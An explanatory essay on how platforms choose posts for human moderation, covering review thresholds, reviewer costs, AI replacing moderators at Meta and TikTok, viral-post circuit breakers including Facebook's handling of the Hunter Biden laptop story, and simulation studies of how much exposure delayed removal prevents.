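A common way to choose posts for human review uses two fixed thresholds. Software removes posts whose expected harm is above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. The thresholds don't change with reviewers' workload, so reviewers can get more posts than they can handle during a crisis and too few on a quiet day.

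Expected harm can also be a poor guide to which post a human should review. Two kinds of post show why, if the benefit of a good post counts as negative harm. Half of kind A posts do one unit of harm and half do one unit of good, so their expected harm is zero, exactly on the borderline between keeping and removing. Whichever the software does, it loses half a unit per post on average. One in ten kind B posts does 20 units of harm and the rest do one unit of good, so their expected harm is 1.1. The software removes them all and loses an average of 0.9 units of good per post. Human review of a B post therefore prevents almost twice as much loss on average as review of an A post, even though B is further from the borderline.

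Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that adds a post to the review queue if the weighted loss that a review could prevent exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. When reviewers become free, they take a post from the kind with the longest line, adjusted for how long that kind takes to review. Compared with a benchmark that has the same reviewers, relying only on AI or sending every post to people can cause extra losses that grow in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. The algorithm's extra losses grow only with the square root of that time, so they about double when posts circulate four times as long.

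The queue also affects what the classifier can learn, because it trains on reviewers' decisions, which exist only for posts that reached a reviewer. If a classifier confidently approves a harmful kind of post, nobody reviews it and the error persists. Lykouris and Weng therefore give priority to posts whose labels would improve the classifier most, but allow only one such post to wait at any time so that they don't displace other reviews. Review by reach also supplies some of the missing labels, since popular posts go to reviewers even if the classifier rated them harmless.

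Their model assumes that a post's views arrive at a constant rate until it goes out of circulation, so it gives no reason to wait and see whether a post will spread. Gocmen and colleagues let the rate of views change but take the contents of the queue as given. A real platform has to decide both which posts enter the queue and which to review next.

### What review costs and who still does it

At Meta's 2021 workload of about 133 items per reviewer per day, each review costs about $1.20 in wages if reviewers earn $20 an hour. Managers, offices and training would add to that. Thirty seconds of work at the same wage would cost 17 cents, one-seventh as much.

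Tonneau and colleagues used the same wage, adjusted for purchasing power, to estimate what dealing with hate speech would have cost Twitter. They simulated a review queue that ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and by engagement in the first ten minutes. Reviewing tweets soon after posting, with the number of moderators Twitter reported, would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Engagement fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated.

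Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English, and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. For German alone it would have cost about $21 million a year. The researchers assumed a more laborious review process than platforms probably use, so these estimates should be high. But they cover only hate speech, and the company also has to deal with scams, threats and other harmful content.

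Platforms have been relying less on human moderators. TikTok had 3,738 for the European Union in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). That leaves one moderator for about every 51,000 monthly users. The decline may have stopped for now, as TikTok had added 64 moderators since the previous half-year. Social Media Today reports that automation made 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals in the EU over those six months, without human review.

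Meta has gone further by using AI to replace reviewers as well as to decide what they see. Its count of about 15,000 reviewers dates from 2023. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside firms, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) said AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Both examples stand out for their consequences for one person, regardless of how many people saw a post.

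By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests at Meta that had previously gone to people, and the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also gives the 50% figure, but the headline applies the 90% to staff rather than to requests. The two are different because a company could automate 90% of its nudity review requests and still need many of its people for harder cases.

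Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. But in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays a Guardian report from November, employees describe "skeleton teams" after layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, and AI tools that miss nuance, especially outside English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee told the Guardian of trying to reach certain teams about a problem and finding that they no longer existed.

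Both accounts could be true. A system can beat reviewers on average and still do worse in particular languages or on satire, and an average over items gives an obscure comment the same weight as a post with ten million views. There is little independent evidence. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since outperformed, caught most hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones. But they gave it no examples to learn from, whereas Meta trains its models on human reviewers' past decisions.

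If AI reviewers are as good as Meta says, a second review becomes cheap enough that a platform could afford one even for posts with very few views. Human reviewers' time would then be best spent on posts that an AI reviewer is likely to misjudge and many people will see. Somebody still has to find out where the AI makes mistakes, and a platform that cuts its human reviewers will have fewer new human decisions to check the models against.

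## What happens to an output while it waits for review

While an item waits for a reviewer, a platform can let it keep spreading, cap its audience at a few people, or slow its spread. If items keep spreading, a slow review hurts the people who see the harmful ones, while holding items back shifts that burden to the makers of harmless ones.

Suppose a post doubles its views every hour and a review takes three hours. One platform sends posts to a reviewer at 10,000 views, so this post has 80,000 views when the reviewer decides. A second platform stops every post at 25 views until someone approves it, so the post still has 25. A third also sends posts to a reviewer at 10,000 views, but stops recommending them during the review, so they spread only when people share them directly. If direct sharing increases views by 25% an hour, the post has about 20,000 views at the decision.

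If the post is harmful, the second platform does best by a wide margin. If it is harmless, its maker loses nothing on the first platform, while the second delays the post by three hours and the third withholds about 60,000 views before the decision. The second platform also has to review far more posts than the other two.

### Letting posts spread first

When TikTok sends a popular video to a moderator, the video is already spreading. TikTok does not tell California how many views count as "a high number", and it mentions no pause in distribution while the moderator decides. Only videos that its software flags as suspicious but can't resolve must wait for a moderator before they are posted. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation*, written for users outside the United States, describes the review of popular videos in almost the same words.

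According to Andrew Kaung, a user safety analyst at TikTok from December 2020 to June 2022, a video that no software had flagged and no user had reported went to a moderator at the time only when it reached 10,000 views. He gave this figure in an interview for the BBC's *'It stains your brain'*, as relayed by Byline Times' *The Link Between Social Media Algorithms and Online Radicalisation*.

TikTok replied that 99% of the content it removes for breaking its rules comes down before reaching 10,000 views, and that it also carries out proactive investigations. The 99% is less reassuring than it sounds, because few videos reach 10,000 views anyway. If TikTok's views followed the power law used earlier, scaled to the platform's average of about 2,500 per video, roughly 98% of videos would never reach 10,000. In that case, even if a platform removed videos at random, long after posting, about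 98% of the videos it removed would have fewer than 10,000 views.

The figure also leaves out violating videos that TikTok never found. The other 1% can still account for a lot of views. If 1% of the 184 million videos that TikTok removed in the first quarter of 2026 had each passed 10,000 views, those 1.84 million videos would have had more than 18 billion views in total.

The first 10,000 viewers are not a random sample of users either. Kaung said engagement drives TikTok's recommendations whether people react well or badly, and was alarmed that the app showed some teenage boys violence and pornography. A violent clip probably first reaches the people most likely to linger on it, so its early views may do more harm than average.

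### Holding the audience at 25

Spotlight is the part of Snapchat where users submit videos for strangers to watch. According to *Testimony of Jennifer Stout* (Stout, 2021), software checked each video before anyone saw it, and a person then had to review it before more than 25 people could view it. Stout, Snap's head of global public policy, gave the testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

Snap's public description no longer gives the limit of 25. Snap (2023) said that moderators reviewed a video once it "gains more viewership" and before it could reach a large audience. Snap (2026) says that human moderators review a video before Snapchat can recommend it to "a large audience". The limit may still be 25, but the current wording would also fit a limit of several thousand.

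A lower view threshold prevents more violating views but takes more reviewer time. In the earlier example of a million outputs, a threshold of 25 views would send about 26,000 outputs to reviewers, who would need 217 hours, while a threshold of 10,000 would send 29. The lower threshold would prevent 57% of violating views, compared with 26% for the higher one. A backlog wouldn't reduce the 57% if the platform actually stops outputs from gaining views while they wait.

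TikTok could hardly copy this, because its most common view count is around 100 and a limit of 25 views would send most of its roughly 269 million daily posts to a human reviewer. Snapchat has less to review because much of what its users make goes privately to friends. Stout compared those messages to phone calls and the public parts of the app to broadcasting, which has stricter rules. Discover, the app's news and entertainment section, carried only publishers and creators whom Snap had chosen, and moderators reviewed the individual creators' Stories before the app promoted them.

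Holding posts also changes who notices a shortage of reviewers. On TikTok, a slow review means that more people see a bad video, and most will never know that a moderator was supposed to check it. On Spotlight, creators can see that their videos are stuck and complain, which gives the company a reason to keep the queue short, but also to approve videos hastily.

### Stopping a post that is already spreading

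A *circuit breaker* is a rule that slows or stops the spread of an output until a person has reviewed it. It usually relies on *virality-triggered review*, in which an output goes to a reviewer once it spreads fast enough. Most posts never trigger a circuit breaker, so it needs far fewer reviewers than Spotlight's rule.

In *Digital Fidelity and Friction*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in February 2020, the law professor Ellen Goodman proposed that platforms should have a duty to interrupt a message when it reaches a certain level of circulation. A person would then check it against the law and the platform's rules. Goodman modeled the proposal on the trading halts that the New York Stock Exchange adopted after the crash of 1987 to give investors time to take in new information.

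That August, Goodman and the policy expert Karen Kornbluh filled in the details. The exchange stops trading for 15 minutes when prices fall at least 7% from the previous day's close. In *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*, Goodman suggested 100,000 interactions within 12 hours as an equivalent for Facebook. The number came from data on the 300 best-performing new posts from public pages, and marks the point where the biggest posts begin to get many more interactions than the rest. About one public-page post in 10,000 would reach it.

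Users could still view a halted post, but anyone who tried to share it would see a message that it was under review. A reviewer would then remove the post or release it. The proposal's main example is a video promoting hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19, which got 20 million views in 12 hours before Facebook removed it. Goodman and Kornbluh estimated that their trigger would have stopped it within the first few hours. They also conceded that a threshold of 100,000 would often be too high.

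The Center for American Progress' *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation* proposed a milder version. Platforms would stop recommending a fast-growing post about the coronavirus, but people could still post it and send it to each other. The post would go to the top of the fact-checkers' queue and might carry a warning that nobody had checked it yet. The think tank acknowledged that the warning could cast doubt on true posts.

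The two versions also have different triggers. Goodman's is based on the number of interactions, regardless of what a post is about. The think tank would start with posts that resemble debunked claims, or that come from groups and accounts with a record of spreading them. This would stop fewer harmless posts, but the platform would have to decide in advance which claims and people to suspect.

A circuit breaker for posts is only partly like a stock market halt. A market-wide halt affects every trader, lasts for a set time and ends without anyone ruling on whether the prices were right, while a circuit breaker for posts affects only one author and lasts until someone reaches a verdict.

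Engadget's *Facebook is reportedly testing a 'virality circuit breaker' to stop misinformation* reported that Facebook was already testing something similar, which it called a "viral content review system", when the August proposal appeared. In October, Roberts (2020), in *Facebook's new tool to stop fake news is a game changer*, asked how often Facebook used the system. A spokesperson gave no data and could not explain why the system had failed to slow four false election stories, one of which had nearly 3 million views. The spokesperson described it as a backup to ordinary moderation and said few people would notice when Facebook used it.

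### The laptop story

On 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic candidate, Joe Biden. The story alleged corruption involving the family and Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company that had paid Hunter Biden as a board member.

Facebook left the story up and still let users post it, but reduced its distribution before any fact-checker had reached a verdict. Roberts called this the first prominent use of the viral content review system. According to New Public's *Stopping viral toxicity before it starts*, the system caught the link before it could go viral, and Facebook presented the case as proof that software could react faster than human moderators.

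Facebook demoted the story partly because it was expecting a forgery on the subject, which may have mattered more than how fast the story was spreading. In a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Zuckerberg (2024) wrote that the FBI had warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Bidens and Burisma. When a real story matching that description appeared, the company sent it to fact-checkers and demoted it while waiting for their reply. National Review reports that a Facebook employee had passed a similar warning to two of the company's vice-presidents on 21 September.

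The FBI knew more about the laptop than it told the company. The Washington Free Beacon's *FBI Task Force Knew Hunter Biden Laptop Was Real* reports that Laura Dehmlow, who headed the bureau's Foreign Influence Task Force, testified that the unit knew the laptop was real when the New York Post published its story. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee (2024) reported that the FBI had authenticated the laptop nearly a year earlier. The committee also found that Facebook executives had discussed how their decisions would look to a Biden administration, according to the New York Post (2024), which had an interest in defending its original story.

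Facebook had demoted the story because of a suspicion about where the material came from, and the suspicion was wrong. Zuckerberg wrote that the reporting was not Russian disinformation and that "in retrospect, we shouldn't have demoted the story." The laptop was authentic, though that does not make every inference in the story correct.

Few outsiders could have corrected the mistake at the time. Four days after publication, Roberts called the story "most likely fake" and praised the tool. A reviewer can only use the evidence available during the delay. Here the FBI held the decisive evidence, so more fact-checkers would not have helped much.

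Zuckerberg said that Meta had changed its policies and no longer temporarily demotes posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers. His statement does not cover other countries. In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its US fact-checking programme in favour of community notes, which users write and rate, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026). US posts on Facebook therefore no longer await review by professional fact-checkers.

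### Simulating circuit breakers

The laptop case shows how a circuit breaker can go wrong, but not how much misinformation such a rule would stop if platforms used it routinely. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) estimated this in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, using tweets about the same election. They began with 1.04 billion posts from September to December 2020 and picked out false or misleading stories that analysts had catalogued as they appeared. The final data set contains about 10.5 million posts in 454 bursts of activity.

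Their model advances in steps of five minutes:

expected posts in the next step = exp(α + βv)

Here α is the normal rate of discussion, v is the topic's current "virality", and β is the strength of virality's effect. At each step, v increases by the logarithm of the combined follower count of the accounts that just posted, while older virality fades. More posts therefore reach more followers, who write more posts. The researchers fitted the model to each burst separately, then simulated all 454 bursts 500 times under each policy.

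The study simulated removal by setting new posts to zero after a chosen delay, and a circuit breaker by multiplying v by a constant such as 0.9. It also tested nudges, such as prompts that ask users to think about accuracy before sharing, and a "three strikes" rule that bans accounts after they help spread three false stories.

| Policy | Reduction in posts | 89% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
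| Remove everything after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 92.9–94.4% |
| Remove everything after 4 hours | 55.6% | 50.7–59.2% |
| Circuit breaker: cut virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% | 39.4–49.8% |
| Nudge: cut sharing by 10% from the start | 26.4% | 18.1–33.5% |
| Three strikes for verified accounts | 12.7% | 2.3–23% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% | 48.2–58.2% |
| Aggressive combination | 63.0% | 58.4–66.9% |

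After four hours, the circuit breaker is about four-fifths as effective as complete removal. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that even a small reduction in virality can be nearly as effective as removal.

However, a 10% cut in v can be equivalent to a much larger cut in followers, because v is made of logarithms. Suppose the accounts that post in one step have a million followers between them, and no virality carries over from earlier steps. Multiplying v by 0.9 then has the same effect as reducing those million followers to about 250,000. The nudge is closer to an ordinary 10% cut, since it reduces each account's follower count by 10%. It prevents 26.4% of posts when it starts immediately, so a platform that waited four hours and then showed a topic to 10% fewer people should expect to prevent a smaller share.

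Coverage matters at least as much. The circuit breaker's 45.3% reduction assumes that the platform acts on every false story. If it acted on a random fifth of them, the reduction would be about 9%.

The combined policies use more realistic coverage. In the modest policy, the circuit breaker covers 5% of content and cuts its virality by 10% after two hours, and the platform removes a fifth of that content after four hours. The platform also nudges users to share 10% less, keeps existing bans in place, and applies the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. The aggressive policy doubles the circuit breaker's coverage and strength, halves the response times, nudges users to share 20% less, and lowers the follower threshold for three strikes to 50,000.

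These packages reduce posts by more than half, but circuit breakers can account for very little of that. Even instantly removing a random 5% of false stories would prevent only about 5% of the posts. Most of the reduction must come from the nudges and bans, which don't need a reviewer to catch a story as it spreads. The result supports using the packages to reduce misinformation, but it is weak evidence for reviewing viral posts in particular.

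Nobody has tested the policies on a live platform with this design. Twitter may already have been using some of them in 2020, in which case the simulations estimate the effect of adding more. The analysis excludes 90 of the 544 candidate bursts, mostly because the model didn't fit them, and the model would probably fail for stories with heavy news coverage. The outcome counts posts, including replies, so the simulated removal of everything that matches a topic's search terms would presumably delete corrections as well as the false story.

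Users may also respond in ways that the model leaves out. In *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022) projected earlier trends forward and compared them with activity after Facebook began removing anti-vaccine material. Posts in anti-vaccine groups were 63% below the projection, but engagement with the groups' content was 52% above it. The researchers think that people went looking for what Facebook had removed and found it in the remaining groups. A short delay might provoke less of this than removal does, or it might lead people to share screenshots instead.

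### Urgent news and the power to delay it

True stories can spread quickly too, and some are useful only if they do. A flood warning or a video of police shooting at a crowd can be shared as rapidly as a successful hoax, so a circuit breaker that counts shares would hold it just when people most need to see it.

The earlier decision rule can include this cost. Let d be the harm done by delaying one view of a harmless post, and let p and s stand as before for the probability of a violation and the harm per violating view. Pausing a post during review is then worthwhile if

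p × s > (1 − p) × d

With p at 1%, a violating view must do more than 99 times as much harm as a delayed harmless view for a pause to be justified. That is plausible for a dance clip, where an hour's delay does almost no harm, but not for a flood warning. If a classifier has flagged the post and p is 16%, the required ratio falls to about five. A platform can therefore reduce the harm from delays by pausing only flagged posts that are spreading fast, but this means acting on suspicion, as Facebook did with the laptop.

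One objection is that whoever runs the circuit breaker has the power to delay a story until it no longer matters, without having to show that it is false. A demotion before an election may have a lasting effect even if it is later reversed. A government that can't legally suppress a story might get a similar result by warning platforms about it in advance.

The platform can also choose not to use the circuit breaker, and it has a financial interest in doing so. Roberts points out that slowing popular posts reduces engagement and therefore advertising revenue. Kornbluh, in the same article, answers the charge of censorship by saying that a circuit breaker denies people amplification, not the right to post. That distinction is real, but it helps little if a publisher's readers arrive mainly through recommendations.

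A time limit would prevent a temporary hold from becoming indefinite, because the platform would release the post if nobody had reached a decision when the time ran out. Fifteen minutes might be enough for a trained reviewer to check a false polling date against an official website. It would have been too short for the laptop story, since critics told Roberts that Facebook's fact-checking usually took days. The limit also has to account for the queue, because with the 22-minute average turnaround simulated for Facebook's busier Texas reviewers, a 15-minute limit would release many posts unreviewed.

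Platforms can also slow posts without stopping them. The Integrity Institute's *Flatten Virality Curves* suggests a speed limit under which, for example, at most twice as many people can comment on a post each day as did the day before. At that rate, a post with 1,000 commenters on the first day could not have a million in one day until ten days later. It could still become huge, but moderators would have time to notice it first. The rule requires no judgement about content, which makes it harder to abuse. However, it would dangerously slow the spread of flood warnings unless emergency services were exempt.

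WhatsApp set a limit of this kind when it restricted highly forwarded messages to one chat at a time. The number of such messages then fell by 70%, according to a company figure in the Center for American Progress report. The figure includes both true and false messages, so it is evidence that friction reduces forwarding, but not that it improves what people read.

The theoretical paper *Learning from Viral Information* (2022) gives a reason to think that it can. If a feed shows mostly viral stories from the start, people's early choices are copied before much independent information has accumulated, and a false story can become entrenched. The paper proves that a platform with enough users can make popular content more accurate on average by showing less viral material early in a discussion and more of it later. This requires people to have some independent information to contribute, but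 it doesn't require a human reviewer.

Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect. Goodman wants each platform to disclose its triggers and how they work. If Facebook had announced a trigger of 100,000 interactions, outsiders could have checked whether the laptop story had reached it, and whether stories that hurt the other candidate got the same treatment. But a spammer who knows the limit can stay below it by spreading a claim over many copies. To prevent this, platforms could publish the number after a delay or let an auditor inspect it. TikTok and Snapchat currently publish no number.

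There is also a legal reason for neutral criteria. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation*, Frischmann and Benesch describe the First Amendment's protection of free speech as a major obstacle to almost any US regulation of platform design. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that rules requiring friction that ignores content may be among the few that survive a First Amendment challenge. A platform that adopts a circuit breaker voluntarily has much more freedom to choose its triggers, which is partly why critics worry about favouritism.

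Appeals are the remaining safeguard. TikTok lets users appeal if it removes a video or keeps it out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, and Snap says a person decides every appeal about a Community Guidelines violation. Appeals can correct a lasting decision, but most will take longer than a two-hour hold. Authors also can't appeal a hold they don't know about. Facebook's spokesperson expected few people to notice its circuit breaker. Under Goodman's proposal, however, anyone who tried to share a held post would see that it was under review, and its author could object while the story was still news.

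## How much exposure late review prevents

Researchers measure a removal's effect by *prevented dissemination*, the share of an item's predicted audience or engagement that the removal prevented. If a post would have drawn 1,000 likes, shares and comments, and Facebook removes it after 750, prevented dissemination is 25%.

### Removals on Facebook

The term comes from Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, the study in which the top 1% of English-language posts drew 58% of engagement. They followed 2.6 million public posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages between 17 June and 1 August 2023. Their software checked English-language pages every six hours and Ukrainian and Russian pages every two hours, recording each post's engagement and whether the post was still up.

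Facebook removed 0.7% of the English posts, 0.5% of the Russian ones and 0.2% of the Ukrainian ones. The removals prevented only 24–30% of the engagement that a model predicted for those posts, because most of it had occurred before Facebook took them down.

The median post took three hours to reach half of its engagement, and 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours, according to Northeastern University. By a rough calculation, a typical post gains about 17% of its total per hour in the first three hours and less than 1% per hour over the next 45. Removing a post one hour sooner in the first period therefore prevents more engagement than removing it 20 hours sooner in the second. Edelson blames the mismatch between "a fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation", so slowing the feed could help as much as speeding up review.

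The 24–30% figure excludes posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and the crawler could also miss posts that Facebook removed within a few hours. These early removals prevent the most exposure. The researchers could not tell why each post had disappeared, though Edelson says most were some kind of spam. They also measured engagement, which may not rise and fall with views.

### Predicting what a removed post would have received

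An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023), examined posts by 2,551 US news publishers from the weeks around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Its method for predicting engagement is simple enough to follow by hand. For each removed post, the researchers took the average engagement curve of posts still up on the same page and added up the part of the curve after the time the removed post was last seen.

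Suppose a page's surviving posts gain an average of 200 more engagements after their 21st hour. If a post disappears at 21 hours with 600 engagements, its predicted total is 800, so the removal prevented 25% of that total. The study used separate curves for viral posts (those with at least 14,600 engagements) because they keep spreading for longer.

To test the method, the researchers pretended to delete 10,000 posts that were still up. The predicted total engagement for the ordinary posts was within 3.2% of the real total. For the 71 viral posts, the error was 4.5%. The engagement before each pretended deletion was already known, so the whole error is in the estimate of what came after. For a post with a fifth of its engagement still to come, an error of 3.2% of the total is about a sixth of the amount being estimated. The test also can't show whether posts that break the rules spread in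 the same way, because it used only posts that were still up.

In the three weeks before the riot, removals prevented 21.2% of predicted engagement. The median removed post was last seen 21 hours after posting. Because the crawler checked each post only once a day, it missed the many hours that some posts stayed up after they were last seen, so the estimate overstates how much engagement their removal prevented. On 12 January, Facebook began removing older posts. Removals more than 30 hours after posting prevented just 0.6% of predicted engagement in that period.

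All of these estimates assume that people who would have engaged with a removed post don't engage with something similar instead. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, tested a related assumption with a simulator fitted to ten months of Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. They removed accounts that spread low-quality content in two ways, either deleting the accounts' activity after the simulation finished or banning them while it ran. For the methods that were best at choosing accounts, banning them during the simulation reduced low-quality content less than deleting their activity afterward did, because the remaining users reshared more of it. The study covers bans rather than the removal of single posts, but if people replace removed posts in the same way, the Facebook estimates are too high.

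### The 61 most popular removals

Of the 3,843 posts removed in the weeks before the riot, the 61 viral ones (1.6%) had received 44.8% of the engagement. Facebook was slower to remove viral posts than ordinary ones, and the median viral post was last seen 24 hours after it was published. At about that age, a viral post was still gaining almost 1,600 engagements an hour, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary post.

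Figures from Goldstein and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many engagements a reach trigger could have prevented. On these pages, 9,768 posts went viral in the three weeks, or about 465 a day. At Meta's 2021 pace of about 133 items per reviewer per day, four reviewers could have checked them all. The 61 viral posts that Facebook later removed had a predicted total of about 2.1 million engagements. If reviewers had removed each one at 14,600 engagements, the posts would have received about 0.9 million in total, and the removals would have prevented roughly 1.2 million, or nearly 60% of the predicted total. Facebook's 3,843 actual removals together prevented about 1 million.

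This estimate assumes that reviewers decide instantly. If the 61 posts had gained half of their remaining engagement while waiting for a reviewer, the share prevented would have been just under 30%, not much better than the 22% Facebook achieved on viral posts. To get the full benefit, Facebook would have had to hold the posts during review or use a lower trigger. But the estimate counts only violations Facebook eventually found, and reviewers who looked at all 9,768 viral posts might have found others.

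### Months of delay in European records

The European Union requires large platforms to explain their moderation decisions to affected users, and it collects the explanations in a public database. *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares the date of posting with the date of the decision in the 2024 records where five platforms said they had acted because content was illegal.

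An exponential curve fitted to each platform summarises the delays. It treats every illegal item as having the same chance of removal each day. The half-life τ is the time it takes to remove half of the items, and the mean delay is τ/ln 2, or about 1.44τ.

| Platform | Records | Half-life (days) | Mean delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93,358 | 4 | 6 |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 21 | 30 |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 60 | 87 |
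| Snapchat | 2,142 | 94 | 136 |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 198 | 286 |

These numbers are very approximate. When the researchers fitted the curves to better capture the slowest removals, every half-life was at least 340 days, and TikTok's was the longest at 1,221. Mean delays also varied by type of illegal content, from 1 to 54 days on TikTok and from 12 to 2,362 on YouTube. *When transparency falls short*, an audit of moderation around an election, found that delays rose at YouTube, Facebook and several other platforms in late August and early September 2024. The audit suggests that platforms may have left posts from the election period until after the vote.

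The records are also a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Only about one in 10,000 of TikTok's decisions cited illegality, because a platform can usually cite its own rules instead.

The mean delay before removal can be long even when few people saw the content. Suppose a platform removes one video within an hour, before it can reach millions of people, and another after two years and a dozen views. The mean delay is about a year, yet the platform has prevented nearly all of the views. Truong and colleagues point out that content that stays up for a long time tends to become less visible, so fewer people are likely to report it. A platform that reviewed strictly by reach would have a very long mean delay, because it would leave obscure violations up indefinitely.

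To estimate exposure, the researchers simulated about 10,000 users whose follower links came from real Twitter accounts. At each step, a user writes a new post or reposts one from their feed, favouring posts that are appealing, recent and already widely shared. About 1% of new posts are illegal. Each illegal post has a fixed chance of removal at every step, which produces the exponential curve. Removal deletes the post from every feed. For each setting, the researchers ran the simulation 70 times with removal and 70 times without.

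When the mean delay was below about nine hours, removal reduced illegal content by 95–100%, whether measured by posts in circulation, views or people reached. With a mean delay of one day, views and reach fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference. The effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation hardly changed when the researchers varied how much of it users posted, how many accounts posted it often, or the shape of the network.

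The simulation always makes illegal posts exactly as attractive as legal ones. If real ones are more attractive, delays do more damage. The simulation also gives every platform the same Twitter-like feed. People find YouTube videos through searches and recommendations long after upload, so a removal after two months may still prevent many views, even though YouTube's removals come far too late to matter by the simulation's standard.

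The nine-hour result deserves the most caution. Verdolotti and colleagues built their model on the same simulator, SimSoM, and found that it reacts too slowly over short periods. The median time from a post to its first reshare was 4.9 hours in their simulation and about six minutes in the real tweets. If the illegal posts in the earlier simulation also spread too slowly at first, a nine-hour delay would prevent less than 95% of exposure on a real platform.

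### Why estimates for a one-day delay differ

Removal after roughly a day prevented 21% of engagement on Facebook news pages, but about 60% of views in the simulation. The gap is probably due partly to the slow start of simulated posts and partly to the spread of removal times. When removal times follow an exponential curve with a mean of one day, a quarter of illegal posts come down within seven hours, and these early removals account for much of the prevented exposure. The crawler in the Facebook study visited once a day and would have missed many of them.

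In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023), Schneider and Rizoiu tested a fixed 24-hour deadline and were more hopeful about late removal. They model a discussion as a chain reaction in which each harmful post directly prompts an average of n more harmful posts. If n is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − n) posts, counting the original.

Now suppose that a platform removes every harmful post in the chain after a fixed delay. Each post then has time to prompt only m others, where m is smaller than n, and the average chain shrinks to 1/(1 − m). The reduction in harm is

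(n − m) / (1 − m)

If n is 0.8, the average chain has five posts. If removal prevents a quarter of the direct responses, m is 0.6 and the average chain is cut in half, to 2.5 posts. If n is 0.4, preventing the same proportion shortens the chain by only 14%. Late removal therefore shortens chains most when posts are most contagious, because each response it prevents would have led to several more.

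The researchers fitted the model to two sets of tweets from the second half of 2022: 479,051 with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. For typical discussions, removal after 24 hours reduced harm by 29% in the climate set and 13% in the nationalist set. To reduce harm by 20%, a platform could wait more than a day to remove the climate tweets but only 2.2 hours to remove the nationalist ones. The climate discussions were more contagious, with a typical n of 0.75 compared with 0.44.

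In the model, removing a post after a day can still prevent some exposure because response times follow a power law, which leaves a long tail of late responses. Half of the direct responses to a typical post arrived within about 7 minutes for #climatescam and 14 minutes for #americafirst. But by the model's formula, about 14% of the direct responses to a #climatescam post and 19% of those to an #americafirst post come after the first 24 hours. If responses declined exponentially with the same half-lives, practically none would come that late.

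How much exposure late review prevents therefore depends heavily on how long content keeps drawing engagement. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates that a post gets half of its engagement within 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. By these estimates, a review finished a day after posting comes after most of the engagement on Twitter but before most of it on YouTube.

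Their reductions also require the platform to remove every harmful response within 24 hours of its posting. Review by reach would not do that, because most responses never become popular enough to trigger a review. If the platform removes only the original post, the average chain has 1 + m/(1 − n) posts and the reduction is n − m, or about 10% for #climatescam and 9% for #americafirst. The model also counts posts, not readers, so it treats a response that nobody reads as being as harmful as one with a million readers.

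### Shortening the time before detection

A platform can be slow to notice a post or slow to decide how to act on it. According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms report acting within a median of 24 hours of being notified. For 2022, platforms in Germany and Austria reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours. Since the European records show mean delays of weeks or months from posting to removal, most of the delay seems to come before anyone notifies the platform. The comparison is loose because the figures cover different content and use different kinds of average.

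Legal deadlines can't shorten this earlier period, before anyone complains. Germany, for example, used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint. Tighter deadlines can also make decisions worse by leaving reviewers less time to check the law. The researchers suggest that platforms immediately remove only obviously illegal content, and restrict the circulation of doubtful content while they assess it.

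A reach trigger could speed up detection for posts that become popular, but it has to fire early. A typical Facebook post gets half of its engagement within three hours, so a trigger that fires at that point is too late to prevent that half, even if the reviewer decides immediately.

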